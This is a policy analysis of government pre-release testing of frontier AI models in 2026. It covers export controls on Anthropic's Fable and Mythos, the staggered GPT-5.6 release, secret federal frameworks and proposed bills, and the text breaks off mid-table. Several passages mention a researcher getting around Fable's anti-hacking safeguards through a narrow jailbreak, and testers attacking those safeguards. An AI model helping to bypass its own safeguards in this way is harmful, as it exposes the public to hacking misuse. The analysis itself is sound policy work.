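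Suppose complying with a request costs a developer c, and refusing carries a probability p of a government penalty that costs it L. A developer that cares only about money will comply whenever p × L is greater than c. If, for illustration, a two-week delay costs $100 million and a ban would cost $1 billion, the developer will comply when the chance of a ban is above 10%. A request can therefore bind a company even if no official makes a threat. The pressure comes from L, which depends on things testers don't control, such as export controls and federal contracts.

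*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel 2026), written for the James Madison Institute, offers China as a precedent. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. A year later it required public-facing generative AI services to register and pass security assessments. Regulators then started withholding approval until satisfied that a model was safe and fit "core socialist values", which turned the registry into a licensing system.

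Registration in China was compulsory from the start, so it shows a mandatory rule getting stricter rather than a voluntary test becoming mandatory. This makes it a weaker precedent than it looks. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, adds that China's reviews, unlike the American tests, are tied to censorship, but still warns that a safety review without clear limits "can drift into a licensing regime".

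### The harms that critics expect

Loesel worries mainly that the government would gain leverage over developers. If a developer needs only the government's approval to start earning revenue, an administration can demand concessions, and a later administration can demand different ones. An administration could also favor companies it likes and delay the products of those it doesn't.

Licensing could lead to pressure on speech. Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) compares approval of AI models with the government's review of books by former national security officials, a much narrower process that has still produced years of disputes over legitimate speech. American constitutional law strictly limits "prior restraint", which means requiring official permission before someone can express something. A pre-approval law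 could therefore be unconstitutional if models count partly as speech, according to an article on the website of Encode, an AI policy group.

Approval could also be slow. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, while developers often build a model in months. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody has proposed a years-long review of AI models, but agencies do miss deadlines.

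Lyons, at the American Enterprise Institute, shares the investors' worry that the cost of an approval process would fall hardest on start-ups. He adds that holding all companies to the same requirements would make their products more similar and leave them fewer ways to compete. He recalls that Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, and quotes the economist Harold Demsetz as saying that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". Altman had reversed his position on licensing by June 2026.

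One objection comes from Helen Toner, a researcher worried about AI risks and interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She said in the article on Encode's website that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their own models internally. Barriers to release would not address those risks, and would lengthen the time that companies have advanced models that outside experts can't examine.

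### The agreements of May and the order of June

The testing agreements that NIST announced on May 5 left developers free to release whatever they liked. Two days later, Loesel presented these agreements as the alternative to licensing. The White House was reportedly considering a much stronger measure at the time, a review by security agencies before any release.

The order that Trump signed on June 2 did not go that far. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to pick the "trusted partners" that get the model early. In the order's text, the 30 days come before the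 release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. Many press reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation, according to the Brennan Center. The order doesn't specify what happens if officials still object after 30 days. A developer could legally go ahead, but the Brennan Center thought companies knew they might face legal and financial consequences.

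Section 3 of the order, which contains the testing scheme, ends by stating that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does limit the scheme, but only narrowly, because a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The subtitle of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the scheme as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

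The US center had little to do with any of this, because the order gave NIST only a consulting role.

### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 was for selected organizations. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back.

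On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models off for everyone.

The order was literally a license requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce's export bureau can tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a license to export something. The essay gives reasons to doubt that the bureau had the authority to do so in this case. The rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its code or weights. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In addition, the section Commerce cited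 concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered almost all foreigners.

Commerce might answer that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the essay points out that the same rules exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Someone sued over the order on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. The doubtful legal basis gave Anthropic little protection anyway, because it had to comply before a court could rule.

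The evidence of danger is also disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so, added that other models still on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The case for acting was that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking ability. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reasoned that if those safeguards were easy to break, the danger could be as large as those that justify intervention in other industries. That is a fair argument for having a power to intervene, but it depends on a measurement that the government never published.

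Testing bodies exist to make such measurements. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and private teams had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the officials who received Amazon's warning had not taken part in these evaluations. The restraint therefore came from outside the testing process and went against its results.

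The US center appears mainly at the end of the story. Anthropic built a new filter and said the center's researchers had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. On June 26, Commerce began letting more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day, after about 19 days away. If the center influenced the outcome, it probably helped Anthropic re-release its product.

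The terms of the return looked more like licensing than anything before them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said Commerce could restore the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised to give the government new models to test before release. It had allowed such tests before, but this time it had just lost its best product for almost three weeks, which makes it harder to see the tests as voluntary.

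*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the export order as further retaliation against Anthropic. The company had quarreled with the Pentagon for months, and a federal judge had found that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for it was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Dean Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, so what happened to it next makes pure retaliation less likely.

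### The delay of GPT-5.6

In late June the two White House offices that Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios lead, which handle cybersecurity and science policy, asked OpenAI to start by offering its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a few customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials made the request because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like".

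OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout and began with about 20 partners on June 26. Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI described the process more gently, as sharing names and receiving feedback. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default".

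Thirteen days later, on July 9, OpenAI released the model to the public. The US center was more involved this time. It ran additional tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. According to Transformer's July report, however, the center had little influence on the decision. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Nobody has said what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell whether they made the model more secure or only made officials view it more favorably.

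A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. This accurately described the June order. But two weeks earlier, a source had told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model, and OpenAI waited until they had finished.

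The OpenAI and Anthropic cases together are the best evidence for the critics' prediction. Officials asked both companies to hold back a model. OpenAI agreed and kept some control over its launch, while Anthropic refused and lost its model at a few hours' notice. The next developer to receive such a request will remember both outcomes, so p in the formula is now well above zero.

The critics are also right that early access makes this kind of restraint possible. The White House could ask for a delay because OpenAI had already shown it what GPT-5.6 could do. If early access ended, officials would learn what new models could do only at launch. They could still act then, as they did with Fable, but a ban after launch cuts off customers who have already built the model into their work.

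Critics describe the result as informal licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's use of existing laws "a backdoor licensing regime". Ball said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that Ball took a job at OpenAI in mid-June. His new employer had a stake in the question, but he had criticized the export order before taking the job.

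### The secret framework

The June order called for a framework to turn these improvised talks into a regular process. On August 4 officials presented it to a group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the officials did not plan to publish it. It also reported that companies had sent edits to a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they were relying partly on memory. In June the White House had also told the US center to stop publishing its assessments.

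Outsiders know about the framework from unnamed attendees. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices will review the models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the developer's own employees will have only limited access to a model while officials have it. That limit would partly address Toner's concern about internal use, but only for a month.

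The framework excludes open-weight models. It also seems to exclude less advanced developers, so Lyons's start-ups would avoid the direct burden of a review. Some smaller companies are still unhappy because they fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved", a label they may have no way to earn. Others think the exemption will help them catch up. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

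Thierer told Semafor that Trump's team was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden (*White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules than Thierer does, also objected to a rulebook that only technology companies had seen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country could not regulate AI with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

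| Event in 2026 | Who held a model back | What the US center did |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | Nobody | Signed them and tested models |
| Executive order, June 2 | Nobody, though the NSA decides which models it covers | Had no role of its own, and its parent agency only gives advice |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable, June 12 | Commerce's export bureau | Tested the improved safeguards before the controls ended |
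| Delay of GPT-5.6, late June | Two White House offices | Ran extra tests before the public release |
| Secret framework, August | Nobody is known to have used it to stop a release | Its part is not public |

The move toward control has also not been steady. On September 29 six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump that relies on safety policies and audits the companies arrange themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have their boards aim to review compliance by January 31, 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. Officials steadily building a licensing system would be unlikely to choose this route. But they have kept the export power, so the accord does little to reduce the risk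 companies take by refusing them.

Public evidence for the harms critics expected is strongest for unequal treatment and weakest for pressure on speech. The known conditions from the summer concerned security, and no report describes officials asking for changes to a model's answers about politics. Because of the secrecy, such a request might not have become public.

### Worse than an "FDA for AI"?

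The Cato Institute opposes an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But Cato's Juan Londoño argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the informal system might be worse. The FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can challenge its decisions. Congress has defined what the agency may do and can question its officials. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over a third party's claim, and the government published no expert evaluation.

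The argument goes too far when Londoño concludes that companies which don't submit to the "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had submitted to testing, and the export order came anyway, after it refused to take its model off the market. The episode supports a more worrying conclusion, that cooperating with the testers doesn't protect a company from officials elsewhere in government.

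Whether the informal system is worse also depends on how much developers value speed. In 2026 it delayed Anthropic by 19 days and OpenAI by 13. A fair and open agency that took six months to review every model would delay a developer as long as 13 two-week interruptions. Many companies would then choose the informal system, even though it is arbitrary. They might choose differently if one interruption could ruin a stock market listing, or if they were out of political favor.

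After the August meeting, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that a secret framework like this was worse than none. An evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a company's claims, and a secret one can't do that. Londoño accepted that officials should hide details that could help attackers, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. Londoño is right about public trust, but "worse than none" is too strong, because a private test can still lead a developer to fix a flaw, as the UK institute's reports to OpenAI did in 2025.

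Londoño asked Congress to set up a system that would apply only to significant risks, with clear criteria and constitutional checks on the officials who run it, which is far from abolishing tests. Most of the complaints concern officials who acted without a published test or hid the results of one. Closing the US center would leave the export bureau and the White House with all the powers they used in June, and make them depend even more on phone calls from company executives. The licensing argument would justify closing the center only if the center's tests gave officials a power they otherwise lacked. The nearest example is the early look at GPT-5.6, which OpenAI gave to the White House directly rather than through the center.

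### Kicking the tires, or checking before launch

Before any of this happened, Ball and Kevin Frazier had proposed a way to keep testing voluntary. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) suggested that developers give the US center two or three weeks with any model that had important new abilities. If the center found a serious cyber threat, it would warn CISA, whose director could then draw on an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. The release would still go ahead, and the time would be used to strengthen defenses.

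This would need no new law, but it might require a broad reading of an existing one. The fund becomes available when a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier thought the mass release of a strong hacking model would probably qualify, but a lawyer could object that a product launch is not a specific incident, however dangerous the product.

They also argued that the president could not force developers to take part. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about military supply, but its information powers are meant for finding weak points in the country's industrial base and are poorly suited to compelling disclosure of a model. They dismissed two other laws more quickly and did not discuss export controls, which Commerce used five weeks later.

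Ball and Frazier expected companies to agree partly from self-interest, since no company wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a federal test. They added that a voluntary system was the most likely to keep a mandatory one "off the table". The argument is sensible, but it also describes a mild version of what critics fear, because companies would agree partly to avoid something worse. The plan stays voluntary only if officials cannot act against a developer that declines the test or ignores the advice that follows.

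Sexton drew the opposite lesson from the summer. Third Way wants the most powerful models to pass a compulsory review before release, and would block the release of any that fail. Sexton denied that this would hand the government a standing veto, since "that is already the status quo". A statute would make the veto predictable. Decisions would have time limits, officials could reverse them, and the public would see as much of the reasoning as security allowed.

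The US center could run the reviews, or the government could license private auditors to do it, as some bills in Congress propose. Sexton acknowledged that an agency like the center can be slow, and that placing the decision in the executive branch would let a future White House interfere, much as this one did with Fable. The center's budget was also far too small for the job. Private auditors might resist political pressure better, but they would depend on developers' fees.

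Anthropic's position is close to Third Way's. It protested the export order, but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Transformer, which favors oversight, called the export order "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Cato, Third Way and Anthropic all want Congress to write the rules, but they disagree about what should happen when a review is inconclusive. Cato would worry more about officials blocking a harmless model, while Third Way would worry more about a dangerous model reaching the public.

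Whichever system Congress chose, it would also have to deal with the power Commerce used in June. If a law only added a compulsory test, the export bureau could still withdraw developers' models after they passed it.

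## How the dispute shapes the design of public testing bodies

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would limit who can stop a model, and its representatives quietly pitched it to lawmakers in autumn 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other department or agency could suspend a model.

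But the draft might not prevent a repeat of June. The export order came from Commerce itself and formally restricted who could use the models, so a government lawyer could argue that it was not a suspension. Details like this are hard to settle because a feature that addresses one criticism of government testing often strengthens another.

### The proposals before Congress

The most modest proposal, H.R. 9363, would write the US center's current work into law. It largely overlaps with one part of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. They later split the draft into separate bills because the full version would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that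 Obernolte then hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026, a Senate bill, is a new version of the bill that failed in 2024. Its text also went into the House draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Three other proposals would go much further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to a December 4 comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*. Unlike GAAIA, none would override stronger state laws.

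| Proposal | Who would test | Power over releases | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The US center, if developers agree | None | A House committee approved it in June; no floor vote by mid-September |
| GAAIA draft | The US center and private auditors | Developers need an auditor but can ignore its advice | Its sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors | The government could block dangerous models | Introduced in July; Trahan has since revised it |
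| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | Developers need approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff has introduced it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

None of these is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats take control that month, so Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, may return as its chair. The framework she published in October includes compulsory access for testers, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

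### Legal basis

Writing the center into law would answer Paul Winfree's complaint that Congress never created it, and would give Ryan Nabil much of what he asked for. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) lists the center's duties and denies its director any power to regulate. Some senators also see a commercial benefit in a statute. They argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, that clear standards preserve companies' incentives to build trusted American models.

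But a statute makes a small office more likely to last and grow. According to its record, the House Science Committee has already expanded the center's job, adding by voice vote a duty to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. This would have the center do more on loss of control over AI, the kind of risk that Michael Kratsios thought had drawn NIST away from its proper work.

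H.R. 9363 has a sunset clause that would end the center's legal protection five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. This would give the center's opponents an advantage, because they could end the protection by blocking a renewal bill, as a few Republican hold-outs blocked a bill in 2024. A commerce secretary could still keep the center open on executive authority, as now, but a researcher who joined in 2030 would have little idea how secure the job was.

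The bill also gives the center's director, whom the commerce secretary would appoint, no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. What happened to Collin Burns could therefore happen again. A fixed term would make the director harder to remove, whether for political reasons or for doing the job badly.

Writing a testing body into law slightly strengthens one version of the complaint that industry has captured it, because developers have lobbied for such a law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all endorsed an earlier bill from 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy, which wanted much stricter rules than the companies did, also endorsed it.

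A badly drafted statute can create an office that is too weak for its job. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the bill created the post in a single line among its definitions. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, this official would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing auditors. An official who starts with no staff would probably have to rely on the companies or the US center for much of that work.

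### Budget

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that a procedural rule prevented a higher figure, because a bill cannot give an agency more than the ceiling the House Appropriations Committee sets, which was $20 million for the center.

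Neither figure is guaranteed, because an authorization only permits Congress to spend a sum, and a separate yearly spending bill decides how much the center gets. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending law for fiscal 2026 allowed "up to" $10 million for the center and at least $55 million for NIST's other work on measuring AI. The measurement science that Kratsios wanted NIST to return to was therefore already getting more than five times as much money as the center.

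A $20 million budget would pay for 57 technical employees and a $100 million budget for about 285, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of the cost per employee, if nothing were spent on computing power. The smaller budget suits critics who worry about waste or a growing agency. But it leaves the center dependent on developers for computing power and expert help, which makes capture more likely.

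A small budget can also cause the delays that critics fear. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that compulsory testing is effective only to the extent that the center can keep up with new models. A short-staffed center holds up every release if the law makes developers wait for the results, but tests very little if the law lets them go ahead once a deadline passes, as OpenAI proposed.

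Suppose five models a year must wait for a test, and each week of delay to one model costs the public $100 million. Raising the testing body's budget from $20 million to $100 million would pay for itself if the extra staff shortened each test by a little over a day. If the tests were voluntary and delayed no models, the extra staff would have to justify the additional $80 million by finding more flaws.

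H.R. 9363 would also let the commerce secretary bypass normal hiring rules and pay experts as much as the vice president earns. That addresses the center's trouble recruiting, but the bill allows no more than 15 such appointments. The loosely drafted cap applies to all appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the secretary's general power to hire staff. A strict reader could conclude that the center may have only 15 people, about half its present size. Obernolte proposed removing the cap and then withdrew that amendment as well.

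### Place in government

NIST offers a testing body a reputation for neutrality and an established process for reviewing publications. But being housed there left the center far from the decisions about Fable and GPT-5.6. NIST's parent department also exists largely to promote economic growth, and Transformer reported that some lawmakers see a conflict between that mission and safety.

They have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a separate testing program at Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Moving the center to Energy or the Pentagon would address the complaint that Commerce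 repeats work that security agencies do better. It would also place the testers with people who are used to keeping their results secret.

GAAIA would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. H.R. 9363 would keep it in NIST and allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study a move. To address the center's lack of influence without moving its senior staff to the White House, the bill would require the White House to include the director in any process it convened among agencies on AI policy. The director could also send findings directly to the National Security Council. Officials could still ignore the director.

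The British institute has gained influence from its position in the Cabinet Office. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted its warnings to a parliamentary committee. Parliament has had a harder time reaching the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. A testing body that reports to ministers may also need a legal duty to answer to legislators, since they are the most likely to notice if ministers suppress a finding.

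### Power to demand access

H.R. 9363 leaves access voluntary. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in tests and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that refused would face daily fines and could not release their models.

If a testing body had the power to demand access, developers could not refuse future tests in response to a harsh report. The body would therefore have less reason to leave out a damaging finding.

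A law can give a testing body access to AI models without giving it control over their release, just as a tax inspector can demand a company's accounts without having any say over what the company sells. Critics have reason to doubt that the two powers would stay separate for AI, after a year in which officials saw a model early and then asked its developer to delay the release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees with libertarian writers that the administration's steps in 2026 amount to de facto licensing.

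H.R. 9363 is meant to keep testing separate from regulation. It would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity on the basis of information that a developer gave the center about it. This would make early access much safer for developers. The bill would not have stopped the export order, however, because Amazon's warning went directly to the administration.

The rule could also cause harm by forcing officials to act without their best evidence, for example if a developer released a model despite data showing that it could help a novice make a nerve agent. The text doesn't make clear whether the rule covers the center's own test results or only what the developer hands over. Congress could add an exception for emergencies. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's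 *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's draft adds a judge, which would make it harder for officials to stretch the definition of an emergency.

A law that gives a testing body access to models also has to define which models it covers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and changing the definition would require a vote in Congress. The threshold protects small companies, and the vote requirement prevents officials from quietly widening the program. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. H.R. 9363 would let officials define the covered systems by what they can do, which adapts better but gives them more discretion.

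The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what critics have predicted, because it would let the center, which began with voluntary tests, control part of how companies develop AI. Hashim and colleagues report that the center could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and could require human oversight of their research, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues favor the bill, but their main complaint is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, more than a year before most of the new safety rules applied.

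### Duty to publish

Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish an evaluation but needs the developer's consent to reveal anything the developer supplied. The bill would not have prevented the halt to public reports in June 2026, because publication is optional and the director could still have followed an instruction not to publish. The bill requires the center's publications to go through NIST's internal review, but only as far as the director finds "practicable and appropriate".

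The bill is much better than current practice at letting companies know whether a test applies to them, which they need to know to prepare for it. It would give the center 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers. The White House's framework is secret, so the public can't see its definition.

A stronger law could require a short public report on every model within, say, 60 days of its release. The report would name the model, describe the tests and summarize the results. Officials could remove details that would help an attacker, but they would have to record the removal. This would make favoritism easier to spot, because the center could no longer report only on Chinese models. It would also help the director in negotiations, since no developer could ask the center to withhold results as a favor.

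Compulsory publication works badly with voluntary access, because a developer that expects an embarrassing report may decline the test, and the center would then learn nothing about the model. If Congress wants to keep access voluntary, it may do better to require a yearly count of evaluations, serious flaws and fixes. Legislators could use that count to judge whether the center is useful without identifying any company. H.R. 9363 requires an annual report on the center's goals and how it measures its performance, so Congress could easily add the count there.

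### Rules on staff interests

H.R. 9363 leaves conflicts of interest to general federal ethics law. Under the bill, the commerce secretary would recommend ways to recruit people, including temporary assignments from outside government. Such assignments would help with the shortage of experts, but would also bring in more people who expect to work for a developer soon.

Strict rules would make recruitment harder. A law could ban staff, for a year after they leave, from joining any company whose models they had tested. If a researcher could earn $1 million a year at such a company and $200,000 elsewhere, the ban would cost that person $800,000, on top of the pay given up while in government. Many good candidates would refuse, and those who accepted might be people who never wanted to work for a developer. The ban would reduce bias toward developers, but it would increase bias toward the safety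 movement, because the center would draw more of its staff from there.

Less restrictive rules would deal with most of the problem. The center could ban staff from holding shares in AI developers, bar them from working on their former employers' models for two years, and publish a list of senior officials' interests. The rules should be strictest for the managers who negotiate access and approve reports. They would not prevent groupthink among people who share a background, but the center could reduce it by asking outsiders who doubt the danger to review its methods.

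### Division of work with private auditors

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private organization that audits AI models under government license and oversight. Under GAAIA, large developers would have to hire one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws.

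Private auditors answer several of the critics' objections. They can pay market salaries, developers can cover the cost, and a president can't dismiss them. Competing auditors may also try more varied methods than one government office would, which fits the libertarian view that no central body knows enough.

Auditors make capture more likely if developers choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their auditors as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract could still be lenient. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring auditors to notify the Commerce Department of any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The body that licenses auditors could go further by assigning them to developers and collecting the fees itself.

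The market for auditors may also be too small. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that GAAIA-style auditing would need an industry of assessors, but there are only about five frontier developers. Few companies will invest in becoming auditors for five customers, and if only two or three do, a developer and its auditor will depend heavily on each other. With so few developers to test, government testers might be faster and more independent.

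In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were considering another arrangement, a watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That authority is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. This model spares taxpayers the cost and gives the industry a large part in its own supervision, so it would satisfy critics of public spending more than critics of industry capture.

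### Britain's unfinished plan

Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Such a law could have made the UK institute's voluntary tests mandatory. Ministers had not introduced a bill by December 2025, according to LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The article called for the institute to become the regulator and enforce a ban on developing superintelligence. In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the government would move beyond voluntary commitments. The minister replied that existing rules already covered AI where people use it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

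In July the government broke up the institute's parent department but left the institute's powers unchanged. Four months later its two directors warned the prime minister, in a letter the institute published, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although the directors remained highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were concerned partly because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models.

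Burnham took the letter seriously but did not propose compulsory tests. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out plans for a cabinet committee on AI and an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The institute would publish proposed international standards. Burnham asked companies to be open about the risks and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can refuse.

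A British law on access would address the criticism that the institute depends on goodwill, but Britain would find it harder to enforce than the United States would. When the White House asked two American developers in September to withhold new models, such a law would have forced them to refuse one government or the other. Britain's main threat would be to restrict sales, which would also deprive British users of the best models. A narrower law might work better. It could require access only before a company sells a model to the British government or to operators of essential services, where a refusal would do the public less harm.

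### Three designs compared

An example with invented figures can show how much depends on whether a public testing body is a standards office, an independent tester with statutory powers, or a licensor of private auditors. Suppose the five frontier models released in a year contain 100 dangerous flaws in total, and developers' own tests miss 30. The testing methods that everyone shares cannot detect 10 of these, and the developers missed the other 20 by chance.

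The standards office costs $20 million a year and never sees an unreleased model. Its published methods help developers find 5 more flaws. The statutory tester costs $100 million, can demand access and must publish, but cannot block a release. It uses its own methods and finds 21 of the 30 flaws. The licensor costs the public $20 million, and developers pay $50 million for five audits. Its auditors use the shared methods and find 15.6 flaws on average, but they play down a fifth of them to keep their clients happy, so only about 12.4 become known.

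| | Standards office | Statutory tester | Licensor of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
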